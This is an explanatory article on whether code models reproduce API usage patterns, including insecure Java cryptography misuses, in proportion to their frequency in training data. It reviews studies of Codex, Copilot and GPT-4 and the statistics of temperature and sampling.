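# Does the frequency of an API usage pattern in training data predict how often a code model writes it?

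## The hypothesis and three ways to state it

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. It learns from a training corpus of code and text that its developers collect, and much of the code comes from public repositories. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes training Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on Python files from 54 million repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their software. Filtering left 159 gigabytes. Nobody had checked whether the files followed good practice.

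A program uses a library or an online service through its API (application programming interface), a set of functions and classes. A program can usually call an API in more than one way for a given task, and each way is a usage pattern. A misuse is a usage pattern that breaks the API's rules for correct or secure use.

According to a widespread hypothesis, code models reproduce whichever usage patterns are most common in their training corpus, secure or not. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, concluded that ChatGPT "seems to replicate usage patterns from real-world software". In their examples, ChatGPT chose the most common and most secure way of obtaining a user's authorization through Google, but it also made the mistakes that programmers commonly make. Newer models still make such mistakes. *From Retrieved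 Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) reports misuse in 36.6% of the valid Java programs that GPT-5.5 wrote for security tasks.

Researchers often use the hypothesis to explain flaws in generated code. *Broken by Default* (2026) attributes missing overflow checks in generated C code to their absence from most C code online. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) suggests that models write passwords into programs because public repositories contain many examples of this. It also suggests that models produce fewer weaknesses in Go because there is less public Go code, so they see fewer insecure examples. The Go explanation is hard to reconcile with the others. The size of the Go corpus should make no difference if what matters is the fraction of examples that are insecure, and less Go code should lead to more mistakes if models do better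 with what they have seen often. "Frequency" has several meanings here, which a concrete case helps to separate.

### One task, three usage patterns

Suppose a Java program has to encrypt a message with AES, the standard cipher for this purpose. AES encrypts exactly 16 bytes at a time. For anything longer, the program must cut the message into blocks and follow a mode of operation, a procedure for applying the cipher to many blocks. The shortest code leaves the mode out:

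```java
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
byte[] secret = c.doFinal(message);
```

Oracle's *Java Cryptography Architecture (JCA) Reference Guide* explains that Java's standard provider then defaults to ECB (Electronic Codebook) mode, so "AES" and "AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding" mean the same thing. ECB encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical message blocks produce identical ciphertext blocks. If a company encrypts its payroll this way and each salary fills one block, anyone who sees the ciphertext can tell which employees earn the same amount, and an employee who knows one salary can tell who else earns it.

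Mouha and Dworkin (2023) point out in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* that ECB also lets an attacker replace one block with another without affecting the decryption of its neighbours. Their review, written for NIST, the US standards institute, lists vulnerabilities caused by ECB in well-known products such as Zoom. NIST has since decided to limit its approval of ECB to a few specific uses.

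CBC (Cipher Block Chaining) mode deals with repeated blocks, but it needs one more ingredient, an initialization vector (IV):

```java
byte[] iv = "0123456789abcdef".getBytes(StandardCharsets.UTF_8);
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding");
c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key, new IvParameterSpec(iv));
```

Before CBC encrypts a block, it combines the block bit by bit (the operation ⊕) with the previous block of ciphertext. The first block has no predecessor, so the IV takes that place. With P for message blocks, C for ciphertext blocks and E for encryption under the key:

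C₁ = E(P₁ ⊕ IV), and after that Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

Repeated blocks inside one message now look different in the ciphertext. But because the IV is fixed, two messages that begin alike produce the same ciphertext up to the first block in which they differ. An attacker who can get the program to encrypt chosen text can also guess the first block of someone else's message, have the program encrypt the guess, and confirm it if the first ciphertext blocks match.

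Changing the IV for each message is not enough to secure CBC if an attacker can predict the next IV. Mouha and Dworkin note that TLS 1.0, a version of the protocol that protects web connections, used the last ciphertext block of one message as the IV for the next. The BEAST attack exploited this.

A safe version draws a new IV for every message and uses GCM (Galois/Counter Mode):

```java
byte[] iv = new byte[12];
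new SecureRandom().nextBytes(iv);
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding");
c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key, new GCMParameterSpec(128, iv));
```

GCM encrypts the message and computes a 128-bit tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. The IV need not be secret and can be sent with the ciphertext, but the program must never use the same IV twice with the same key. Pasting a constant IV into this code would make it a misuse again, even though it uses a recommended mode. Writing the key into the source file is also a misuse, whatever the mode.

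All three programs compile, run and decrypt the message correctly, so they would all pass an ordinary functional test. To compare a model with its corpus, a researcher has to count how often each pattern appears in both. The corpus share of a pattern is the fraction of corpus examples of a given task that use it, and its output share is the fraction of a model's answers to that task that use it. API popularity is the number of times an API occurs in the corpus, however it is used. A corpus with a million calls to Java's `Cipher` class could have a high or low corpus share of ECB.

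A text search for "ECB" undercounts its use because it misses every program that contains only "AES", which defaults to ECB. Mousavi and colleagues also raise this default as an alternative explanation for insecure output, since a model that leaves out the mode ends up with ECB.

### What next-token training favours

A language model writes code as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything before it. During training, the model predicts each token in files from the corpus. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

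Take a context that occurs many times in the corpus, and let q(a) be the fraction of those occurrences that continue with option a. The average penalty in that context is

−Σ q(a) log p(a)

and it is smallest when p(a) = q(a) for every option. With a 64% majority for one option and 36% for the other, a model that assigns exactly those probabilities pays about 0.65 on average (in natural logarithms). A model that puts 90% on the majority pays about 0.90, because the minority cases now cost it so much. Overstating the majority is therefore an error in the eyes of the objective. Chen and colleagues describe the result as code "as similar as possible to its training distribution". A real model only approximates this ideal, since its capacity is finite and most long contexts never occur twice, which forces it to generalize from similar ones.

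A code model is trained to match the distribution of continuations *given the context*, which can be far from the overall frequency. Imagine 1,000 Java files that encrypt with AES, of which 640 use ECB. Another 100 import `GCMParameterSpec`, and none of those uses ECB. A model that has learned this corpus perfectly will almost never write ECB after that import, although ECB is the most common pattern overall. Careless code already in the file can instead make poor code more likely. Chen and colleagues found that subtle bugs in the prompt led Codex to write worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt also asked for correct code.

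A chatbot request is also a context, and it probably looks more like the start of a tutorial or forum answer than the middle of a production file. Even an accurate survey of finished GitHub projects may therefore give the wrong corpus share for the comparison.

### Three claims and what would refute them

The mildest claim is that models call popular APIs correctly more often than rare ones. Work on factual knowledge makes this plausible. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs such as "France" and "Paris" occur together in training data. They then measured how well a linear map approximated the model's computation from the first member of a pair to the second. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82, and the quality of the approximation also correlated with how accurately the model recalled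 facts.

Unlike a fact with a single answer, such as the capital of France, an API has several usage patterns, and the wrong one may be more common. A model trained on a million examples of `Cipher` should learn the names, imports and parameter order, but whether it learns to use `Cipher` securely depends on how those examples use it. The claim would fail if correctness did not rise with API popularity among tasks of similar complexity. Complexity here means how many choices, parameters and steps a correct solution requires. The comparison has to hold it constant because popular APIs may simply be easier to use.

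Proportional reproduction is a stronger claim, that a pattern's share of the output roughly equals its share of the corpus. If 64% of the relevant corpus examples use ECB, about 64% of the answers will too. A gap larger than chance could explain on the same task would refute the claim, but results from small samples vary widely by chance. With 30 answers and a true output share of 64%, the observed share will fall between about 47% and 81% in roughly 95% of experiments.

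The model's average across tasks can also match the corpus average by accident. Suppose the insecure pattern has a corpus share of 90% for one task and 38% for another, which averages to 64%. A model that gives the insecure answer 64% of the time on both tasks matches the average exactly but is off by 26 points on each task.

Under amplification, the most common pattern makes up a larger share of the model's output than of its training corpus, and in the extreme case the model writes nothing else. If the pattern's share of the output is equal to or below its share of the corpus, the claim is false. Amplification applies to safe patterns as well as misuse, so where most programmers use the safe pattern, it would make a model safer than its corpus.

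Amplification and proportional reproduction cannot both be true for a single task with fixed settings. The popularity claim is compatible with either. For example, a model could call a popular API with perfect syntax while amplifying its most common misuse. Measured preferences for particular libraries concern the choice between APIs, which comes before the choice of usage pattern.

### Temperature can amplify a pattern by itself

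The probabilities that a model has learned are not yet its output. Developers and users usually set a temperature T, which reshapes the probabilities before the program that runs the model draws a token. If p(a) is the learned probability of option a, the new probability is

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/T)

or, more briefly, p_T(a) is proportional to p(a)^(1/T). The sum in the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when one option is compared with another:

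log [p_T(a) / p_T(b)] = (1/T) × log [p(a) / p(b)]

A temperature of T thus multiplies the log-odds between any two options by 1/T. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a lower temperature increases the odds in favor of the more probable option. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the limit as T approaches zero.

Suppose an insecure pattern has a corpus share of 64%, its only secure alternative has 36%, and the model has learned these shares perfectly. (The 64% is borrowed from a count of misuse in Java projects on GitHub, which covered many patterns together.) The odds of the insecure pattern are 64 to 36, or 1.78 to 1. At T = 0.4, the exponent 1/T is 2.5, and 1.78 to the power 2.5 is about 4.21. The model would therefore write the insecure pattern 4.21/5.21 of the time, or about 81%.

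| Temperature | Odds, insecure to secure | Output share of the insecure pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 2.05 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 4.21 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 17.8 to 1 | 95% |
| Greedy decoding | no limit | 100% |

The model is the same in every row. A researcher who samples at temperature 0.2 and finds the pattern in 95% of outputs has observed amplification in the output, but has no evidence that training exaggerated the pattern's frequency. Such settings are common. Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was the best temperature for one Codex model when it had a single attempt at each problem, and 0.8 when it had a hundred. Greedy decoding is the least informative setting, because it would produce the pattern 100% of the time whether its corpus share was 51% or 99%.

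The calculation treats the pattern as a single choice, but a model chooses one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature token by token is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole sequences. The difference can reverse the result. Suppose that 40% of examples write the bare string "AES", which means ECB, 32% write "AES/GCM" and 28% write "AES/CBC". If the model made a single choice among the three at T = 0.4, the share of bare "AES" would rise from 40% to about 50%.

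But suppose the model first chooses between closing the string after "AES" and continuing with a slash. The slash has a probability of 60%, because both longer forms need it. At T = 0.4 that rises to about 73%, and the share of ECB *falls* from 40% to about 27%. Greedy decoding would always write GCM, even though ECB is the most common pattern.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

The assistants that programmers use have also been trained further, which can move their output away from the corpus at any temperature. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, which in instruction tuning consists of requests paired with good answers. The objective can still be next-token prediction, but the model now shifts toward the pattern frequencies in the chosen answers. If those answers always encrypt with GCM, the model will shift toward GCM whatever GitHub contains.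 Such selection can have a sizeable effect. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on standalone functions that worked, the proportion of test problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The corpus still matters because it shapes which answers the model tries. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics datasets, each with a recognizable format, and then rewarded correct answers. The models tended to settle on one format and drop the rest. This resembles amplification, but the format they settled on was not always the most common one at the start. In most runs it was the more accurate one. One model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the format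 of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in that of TinyGSM, but it switched to TinyGSM within one pass over the training problems. When the researchers doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining, the initial shares were similar, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though answers in that format had been less accurate at the start.

The problems used in reinforcement learning can also affect output shares. In experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, the share of answers that used one reasoning pattern closely followed the share of problems that suited it. An output share can therefore match the proportions of a dataset other than the pretraining corpus.

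If the encryption task rewards any program that runs and decrypts its own message, ECB scores as well as GCM, and its code is shorter, so there are fewer places to make a mistake. If the score also included the result of a static analyser, which flags suspect patterns in code without running it, the reward could push the model away from ECB even if most of the corpus used it.

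## Codex and Copilot completing code with known bugs

The hypothesis took hold between 2021 and 2023, in studies of Codex and of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on a version of Codex. With both, a programmer typed the beginning of a program and the model continued it. Both are long out of date, but Codex learned by next-token prediction, without the reinforcement learning used to train current assistants, so its output probably resembled its training data more closely than theirs does.

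### "Bad habits" in cryptographic code

Chen and colleagues proposed "a simple mental model" of insecure output, in which Codex picks up "bad habits" from its training data. They gave Codex five prompts asking for code to create RSA keys or set up AES encryption. They collected about 30,000 samples from models of several sizes and discarded some that they expected to crash. RSA is a public-key cipher that is weaker with shorter keys. They counted an answer as clearly insecure if it created an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or used AES in ECB mode.

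The models often chose insecure settings, and the researchers saw no robust trend over a tenfold range of model sizes. They took this as a sign of misalignment, meaning that a model can do what the user wants but does something else. Under the frequency hypothesis, a larger model approximates its training distribution more closely, so its rate of using ECB should be closer to ECB's share of the corpus, whether that share is high or low. If the small models were already close, extra size would change little. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because the researchers did not report how many training files used ECB or short keys.

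In the experiment with buggy prompts, the gap in quality between the code Codex wrote after correct examples and the code it wrote after subtly wrong ones grew with model size.

### Copilot's 89 scenarios

Chen and colleagues called for a larger study of common vulnerabilities, and Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues carried one out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a naive completion could introduce a known type of weakness. Copilot, then in technical preview, generated up to 25 completions for each, which yielded 1,689 valid programs. For each unfinished program, the researchers checked the completions for one particular weakness, by hand or with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser. About 40% of the valid programs contained the weakness being checked for. The researchers did not check whether the programs met the prompt's requirements.

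The rate varied by type of weakness. It was 19% for cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a visitor's input without neutralizing it, and 60% for path traversal, where a user can reach files outside the permitted folder. Pearce and colleagues theorized that the rate varies because Copilot more often reproduces bugs that are more visible in open-source repositories. They gave password hashing as an example. In one scenario, 18 of 20 programs stored passwords insecurely. Copilot often used MD5, a hash function that programmers once considered secure and that still appears in old, unmaintained code.

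This is plausible, but the study inferred what was in the corpus from what Copilot wrote. Because most completions that ran operating-system commands were vulnerable, the researchers suggested that much of the training data might contain vulnerable code of this kind. That inference cannot also be evidence that the training data caused the vulnerable completions. The researchers knew of no security survey of all of GitHub or of the part used for training, and they left the matter to future research.

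The 40% is also a share of distinct programs rather than a strict output share, because the researchers removed duplicates. If Copilot gave the same insecure answer 20 times and five different secure answers once each, the insecure pattern would have an output share of 80% but make up only one of the six distinct programs, or 17%. Copilot's default temperature was also secret, so nobody could correct for its effect.

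In a more informative experiment, researchers made small changes to one prompt for a program that deletes an email address from a database. They checked the generated programs for SQL injection, a weakness that lets an attacker run database commands by putting them in the program's input. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. When the researchers added another, safely written database function to the prompt, none of 18 were. When they made that function vulnerable, 17 of 18 were.

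The training corpus was the same throughout, so the overall frequency of SQL injection cannot explain the difference, but how often it appears with similar surrounding code might. Pearce and colleagues hypothesized that one vulnerable query is the best predictor of others in the same codebase, which could be tested by counting vulnerable queries in each codebase. Surrounding code can also affect whether a model chooses a deprecated API or its replacement.

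They also tried Verilog, a hardware description language that is much less common on GitHub than Python or C. Copilot produced about 11 valid programs per scenario, compared with 20 in the main set of Python and C tasks, and the researchers attributed this mostly to the smaller amount of training data. That is consistent with the claim that models handle popular things more correctly. Yet only 28% of the Verilog programs were vulnerable, compared with 44% in the main set. The scenarios tested different weaknesses, so this doesn't prove that rarity makes code safer, but it shows why correctness and security need to be measured separately.

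*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python scenarios with a newer Copilot. The vulnerable fraction fell from roughly 36% to 27%. Some of the drop may come from changes in the method. In the password scenario above, for example, vulnerable completions fell from 18 of 20 to 0 of 10, but the reviewers now ignored the strength of the hashing algorithm, and weak hashing had been a main reason for the earlier failures.

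One weakness, unsafe loading of YAML, became more common. Python programs that read YAML, a text format for data, from an untrusted source need to use the function `safe_load` or an equivalent precaution. In the three scenarios that tested this, the number of vulnerable programs rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57. Majdinasab and colleagues did not know which version of Copilot the original study had used or how its training data differed. The rise could be due to a change in the training data, the model, its settings or GitHub's filters.

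### Completing code that a programmer once got wrong

Pearce and colleagues used artificial scenarios, while Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) used real mistakes in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* They took 153 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects for which both the faulty code and the fix were on record. For each one, they cut the file off just before the vulnerable lines, had Copilot continue the code, and kept its top suggestion.

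Copilot wrote exactly the old vulnerable code in 35 cases and exactly the fix in 31. Three programmers then reviewed the other 87 suggestions without knowing which original was the vulnerable one. If at least two of them agreed that a suggestion was equivalent to the bug or the fix, it was added to that category. The final count was 51 vulnerable (33.3%), 39 fixed (25.5%) and 63 that matched neither (41.2%). The 51 to 39 split is weak evidence that Copilot is more likely to write the bug than the fix, since 90 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly about one time in four.

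Copilot wrote the fix less often for older vulnerabilities, in 15.7% of cases for those published in 2017 compared with 40.6% for those published in 2019. It wrote the vulnerable code at similar rates for both groups, 31.4% and 34.4% respectively, while suggestions that matched neither the vulnerable nor the fixed code were less common for the 2019 group. The lower fix rate for older vulnerabilities is hard to explain by simple frequency, since an older fix has had more time to spread to other copies of the code.

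Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, ran a similar test on about a hundred times as many cases. Each bug was a single faulty Java statement, such as one with a wrong variable name or a call to the wrong method. They started with 63,923 bugs from popular projects and kept 16,899. They removed duplicates, as well as cases where the fix came with other changes, because those changes could have revealed whether the prompt came from the buggy or the fixed version.

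They tested two Codex models, Cushman and Davinci, and models from two other families, PolyCoder and CodeGen. Each model received the code before the faulty statement and produced one completion of 64 tokens. A completion counted as the bug or the fix only if it matched the whole statement, ignoring whitespace. The table gives the results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Matched the bug | Matched the fix | Matched neither | Bugs per fix |
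|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million parameters | 3,429 | 1,635 | 11,835 | 2.10 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 11,279 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| Codex Cushman | 3,775 | 1,833 | 11,291 | 2.06 |
| Codex Davinci | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |

The models reproduced the known bug up to about twice as often as the known fix, but most completions matched neither. Exact matching can miss a correct statement that is written differently, so Jesse and colleagues checked 401 unmatched completions by hand for one model of each family. About 90% were simply wrong. For Davinci, 3.5% were equivalent to the bug and 4.7% to the fix. If those rates hold for all its unmatched completions, its ratio of bugs to fixes falls from 1.96 to about 1.75.

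Every prompt came from a place where a programmer had made a mistake, and such places may be unusually difficult or misleading, so the ratio does not mean that these models write two bugs for every correct statement in ordinary work. The same selection weakens the conclusion of Asare and colleagues that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. Their dataset contains only cases where developers had failed, 153 in all, so it leaves out any that a developer got right and Copilot would have got wrong.

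The prompt also affected the ratio of bugs to fixes. When Jesse and colleagues added a comment, written by another model, that described the correct code, Davinci produced 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes, a ratio of about 1.03. Part of the improvement may come from the comment hinting at the answer. But a comment generated from the faulty statement also lowered Davinci's ratio, to 1.56, although it raised the ratio for all seven PolyCoder and CodeGen models.

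### One memorized file can look like a common pattern

A model can reproduce a bug because the bug is common in its training data or because it has memorized the file that contains it. Suppose 95% of public programs check a certain input correctly and one well-known file omits the check. If the model has memorized that file and is prompted with the file's first 300 lines, it may well omit the check too. A researcher would record a reproduced bug, even though at most 5% of public programs contain the faulty pattern.

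The relevant frequency in such a case is how many copies of this one file contain the bug compared with how many contain the fix. It describes a single context, not a usage pattern across many programs.

Asare and colleagues doubted that memorization fully explained their results. GitHub had reported that Copilot copies passages of more than 150 characters from its training data only about 1% of the time, whereas it exactly reproduced the bug or the fix in 66 of their 153 cases. Chen and colleagues cite a rate below 0.1% for generated code identical to training data, and say the matches were common expressions that recurred throughout the data.

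These low averages are not very reassuring because they describe Copilot in general use, where most prompts are new. Copilot is much more likely to reproduce code from its training data when the prompt is a long, exact excerpt from a public file than when it is a programmer's own unfinished work.

All the Java bugs had been fixed by February 2019, before OpenAI collected the training data for the Codex models. Jesse and colleagues therefore expected any leaked files to be mostly the fixed versions, which makes the surplus of bugs surprising. But old versions can survive in copies of a project, and nobody counted those copies, so we can't tell from the dates which version was more common in the training data.

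The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted for a median of 265 commits (recorded changes to the code) before someone fixed them, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix instead. A bug that lasts longer has more time to spread to copies of the code, so this difference may indirectly support an explanation based on frequency or memorization. But a bug may also last because it looks natural, in which case Codex could make the same mistake as the programmer without having seen the file.

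Researchers could separate these explanations by renaming the variables and reordering the functions in a prompt, which should disrupt recall of one file more than knowledge of a general pattern. They could also use bugs from private code, or from code written after the training data was collected.

### Why these studies do not test frequency

None of these studies measured a pattern's share of the training corpus, so their results don't show whether a model writes the pattern in proportion to that share, more often than that, or independently of it. Copilot's 33% rate of vulnerable suggestions could fit any of the three, depending on how much of the corpus code for the same tasks is vulnerable.

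For many of the Java bugs, it is unclear what to count. A call to the wrong method might recur in other programs, but a wrong variable name usually makes sense only in its own file, so its frequency in the wider corpus means little. AES in ECB mode and YAML loading are better test cases because many programmers face the same choice.

Later papers nevertheless treated the explanation as more settled than it was. Asare and colleagues wrote that Pearce and colleagues had "empirically proven" that models trained on insecure code can produce insecure code. It is fair to say that they can, but this leaves open how often they do and whether the training code is the cause. Jesse and colleagues wrote that earlier studies "show Codex reproduces vulnerabilities seen in training", citing Asare and colleagues, who had no access to the training data. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in the magazine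 *Communications of the ACM*, invoked "garbage in, garbage out", though it warned that the test programs were synthetic.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues asked for the missing comparison of how common each package (a library that a program imports) was in Codex's output and in its training data. They wanted to know whether training concentrates Codex's preference for certain packages.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

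Copilot is now a different product, so the 40% figure from 2021 is no guide to what it writes today. The GitHub blog post *Copilot* describes its move from a single model to a choice of several between 2024 and 2025.

Models newer than Codex also tend to repeat known bugs. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the code that preceded 546 known defects in Java projects. They scored the first line of each completion for textual similarity to the old faulty line and to its fix. On average, a model produced about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. GPT-4 was right in 12.27% of these cases, compared with 29.85% on normal code, which supports the suspicion that code with a history of bugs is harder to complete than average.

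Of the buggy lines, 44.44% were identical to the historical bug, and for GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%. This could be a sign of memorization, and Guo and colleagues note that faulty and corrected versions of a file can both survive in a project's revision history. A model could also repeat a bug without having memorized it, because there are few ways to get a single line wrong and some mistakes are easy to make. In one of their examples, a programmer wrote `p1` where the code should have read from an object called `p2`, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

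## ChatGPT and Java security APIs: 62% misuse against 64% on GitHub

Mousavi and colleagues' 2024 study of ChatGPT compared the model's misuse rate with a rate measured in public code, which none of the Copilot studies did. The two rates were close, at 62% for ChatGPT and 64% on GitHub. The study also gives the clearest statement of the hypothesis for insecure patterns.

The study covers five security APIs. Two are part of Java. The Java Cryptography Architecture (JCA) provides ciphers, hashes and random numbers, and the Java Secure Socket Extension (JSSE) handles encrypted network connections. The other three come from Google. Its OAuth API lets a program act on a user's account without learning the password, Biometrics handles fingerprint login on Android, and Play Integrity detects tampering with an app or device.

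Mousavi and colleagues used 48 tasks, three for each of 16 functions such as hashing or key storage. They adapted 30 tasks from experiments with human programmers, took six from API documentation and wrote the other 12 themselves. One task was to write "two functions to encrypt and decrypt a given string using a symmetric key". They left hints about security out of the prompts because they wanted to see what an ordinary programmer would get from ChatGPT.

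In September 2023 the researchers sent each prompt 30 times to GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. They do not report the temperature. Of the 1,440 answers, 1,057 contained a valid program, and 946 of those used the intended API. The researchers checked the JCA and JSSE programs with CryptoGuard, a static analyser for cryptographic code, and then reviewed them by hand because the tool overlooks many misuses. In one benchmark it found only 49% of them, although everything it flagged was a real misuse. No such tool existed for the Google APIs, so the researchers relied on manual review, using a list of misuse types that Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs*, had compiled from 69 earlier papers.

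About 70% of the programs contained at least one misuse. The rate was 62% for JCA, 85% for JSSE and 100% for both OAuth and Biometrics. No program used Play Integrity. The JCA rate was close to the 64% that an earlier study had found in Java projects on GitHub. Mousavi and colleagues saw this as a sign of "a potential correlation" between misuse in ChatGPT's code and misuse in the repositories it learned from. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* later tested newer models on the JCA and JSSE tasks, but the comparison with GitHub used GPT-4.

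### Where the 64% comes from

The GitHub figure comes from Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Developer Experience in Using Java Cryptography*. They tested whether programmers with more JCA experience make fewer mistakes with it, and found no such relationship. They started with 183 projects that used JCA, looked for other projects by the same contributors, and repeated this for each new project until they had 2,324. They ran CogniCrypt, another static analyser, on the compiled code, and it flagged 5,897 of the 9,160 lines that used JCA, or 64%. The average project had 3.9 uses, 2.5 of them insecure.

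This sample follows networks of contributors and includes only projects built with Maven, so it is not a random sample of GitHub, let alone of GPT-4's training corpus. The choice of projects makes a big difference to the result. A year later, *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild* (Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz, 2020) used the same analyser on 489 projects and reported at least one misuse in 487 of them (nearly 100%), compared with 72% of projects in the first sample. The researchers checked about half of the results by hand and rejected only 6% as false alarms, so the tool mostly applied its rules correctly.

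The choice of unit makes an even bigger difference. Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov (2018), in *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications*, found at least one misuse in 92% of the apps they collected in 2016, but only about 28% of individual calls were misuses. A researcher could have compared ChatGPT's rate with either figure.

The 62% and the 64% also have different units. The first is the fraction of *programs* with at least one misuse, and the second is the fraction of *uses* that are insecure. A short encryption program may contain three uses, because it creates a key, an IV and a cipher. If each had a 64% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then about 95% of programs would contain a misuse:

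1 − (1 − 0.64)³ ≈ 0.95

If each program used the API three times and mistakes were independent, a program misuse rate of 62% would mean that about 28% of uses were wrong. This is a rough estimate, because mistakes are not independent and some tasks need fewer than three uses. But it suggests that GPT-4's code may have had considerably fewer mistakes per use than the GitHub projects.

The two studies did not apply the same rules either. CogniCrypt reports an error when a program keeps a password in a Java `String`, because, as *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022) explains, strings cannot be changed and stay in memory until Java's garbage collector removes them. This is not among the ten types of JCA misuse that Mousavi and colleagues list. Including it can greatly change the error count for a single class. In the 2020 GitHub sample, errors of this type made up 160 of the 208 that CogniCrypt reported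 for `KeyStore`, the class that stores keys and certificates.

### The match by task

The 62% is an average over nine functions, and GPT-4's misuse rates range from 3% to 100% across them. The table adds up the results of the three tasks for each function and shows how often the GitHub projects misused the main Java class for that function. The GitHub figures come from the 2019 sample except where marked.

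| Function | GPT-4 programs with misuse | Main Java class | Misuse of that class on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 3 of 87 (3%) | `SecureRandom` | almost none |
| Hashing | 16 of 86 (19%) | `MessageDigest` | 92% (2020 sample) |
| Public-key encryption | 20 of 85 (24%) | `Cipher` | at least 93% |
| Digital signatures | 46 of 83 (55%) | `Signature` | at least 93% |
| Keys derived from passwords | 59 of 69 (86%) | `SecretKeyFactory` | at most 13% |
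| Encryption in CBC mode | 78 of 86 (91%) | `Cipher` | at least 93% |
| Message authentication codes | 84 of 88 (95%) | `Mac` | at most 13% |
| Encryption, no mode requested | 89 of 89 (100%) | `Cipher` | at least 93% |
| Key storage | 59 of 59 (100%) | `KeyStore` | at least 90% (2020 sample) |

GPT-4 and GitHub have similar misuse rates for some functions and very different rates for others. Their averages are close partly because of how many tasks Mousavi and colleagues wrote for each function. Hashing accounts for 12% of the GPT-4 programs in the table but 31% of the JCA uses in the 2019 GitHub sample. If hashing also made up 31% of the GPT-4 programs, and the other functions kept their relative proportions, GPT-4's average would fall from 62% to about 52%.

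The disagreement over message authentication codes may disappear if misuse is counted by class instead of by task. Such a code lets a receiver check that a message is authentic, and computing it requires a secret key. In 84 of the 88 programs, GPT-4 used a constant or predictable key. On GitHub, at least 93% of the uses of `SecretKeySpec`, the class that turns bytes into a key, were wrong. GPT-4 chose an outdated algorithm for the authentication code in only five programs, which would fit the low misuse rate of `Mac`.

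Hashing is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The misuse is choosing a broken hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-1. This is a particularly clean test because the program has to name a hash function, and the safe choice, SHA-256, takes no more code than a broken one. GPT-4 mostly used safe functions. The 92% on GitHub includes other errors, such as calling methods in the wrong order, but 400 of the 650 errors that CogniCrypt reported for `MessageDigest` concerned values such as the algorithm's name. Broken hash functions were therefore probably much more common in that sample than in GPT-4's answers.

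One reason may be that the programmers had a different purpose. When Hazhirpasand and colleagues reported misuses to the maintainers of 216 projects, 46 disagreed, mostly because the code had nothing to do with security. Their projects used MD5 or SHA-1 for tasks such as detecting changed files or building the address of a user's picture. Two of the three hashing prompts for GPT-4 asked for an integrity check. If the model had learned that MD5 is common for picture addresses and SHA-256 for integrity checks, it could match its corpus in each context and still be far from the GitHub average.

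Showing a correlation between the model and its corpus would require comparing many patterns, not just one pair of averages. Many misuse rates have also been published, from 28% of Android calls to 100% of projects in the 2020 sample, so it is not very surprising that one of them is close to 62%.

### Old APIs, OAuth and hard-coded keys

Mousavi and colleagues also point to individual choices that seem to copy common practice. For fingerprint login, for example, only 9 of the 31 valid programs used the Biometrics API, while most of the rest used its predecessor, the Fingerprint API, which was deprecated in 2018. GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021, so it could have included about three years of code written after the deprecation. The researchers suggest the split might reflect how common the two APIs were in repositories.

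This could be a good test of frequency, because both options were available in the training period, but the researchers did not count either API in a corpus. The share of answers that used each API is also uncertain, because only 31 of 90 answers were valid programs. If answers that used Biometrics failed to compile more often than the others, the valid programs understate how often GPT-4 chose it.

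The Play Integrity tasks gave a similar result for a different reason. Most valid programs used an older API called SafetyNet Attestation. Play Integrity came out too late to be in GPT-4's training data, so the model could hardly have used it, whether or not it favors common patterns.

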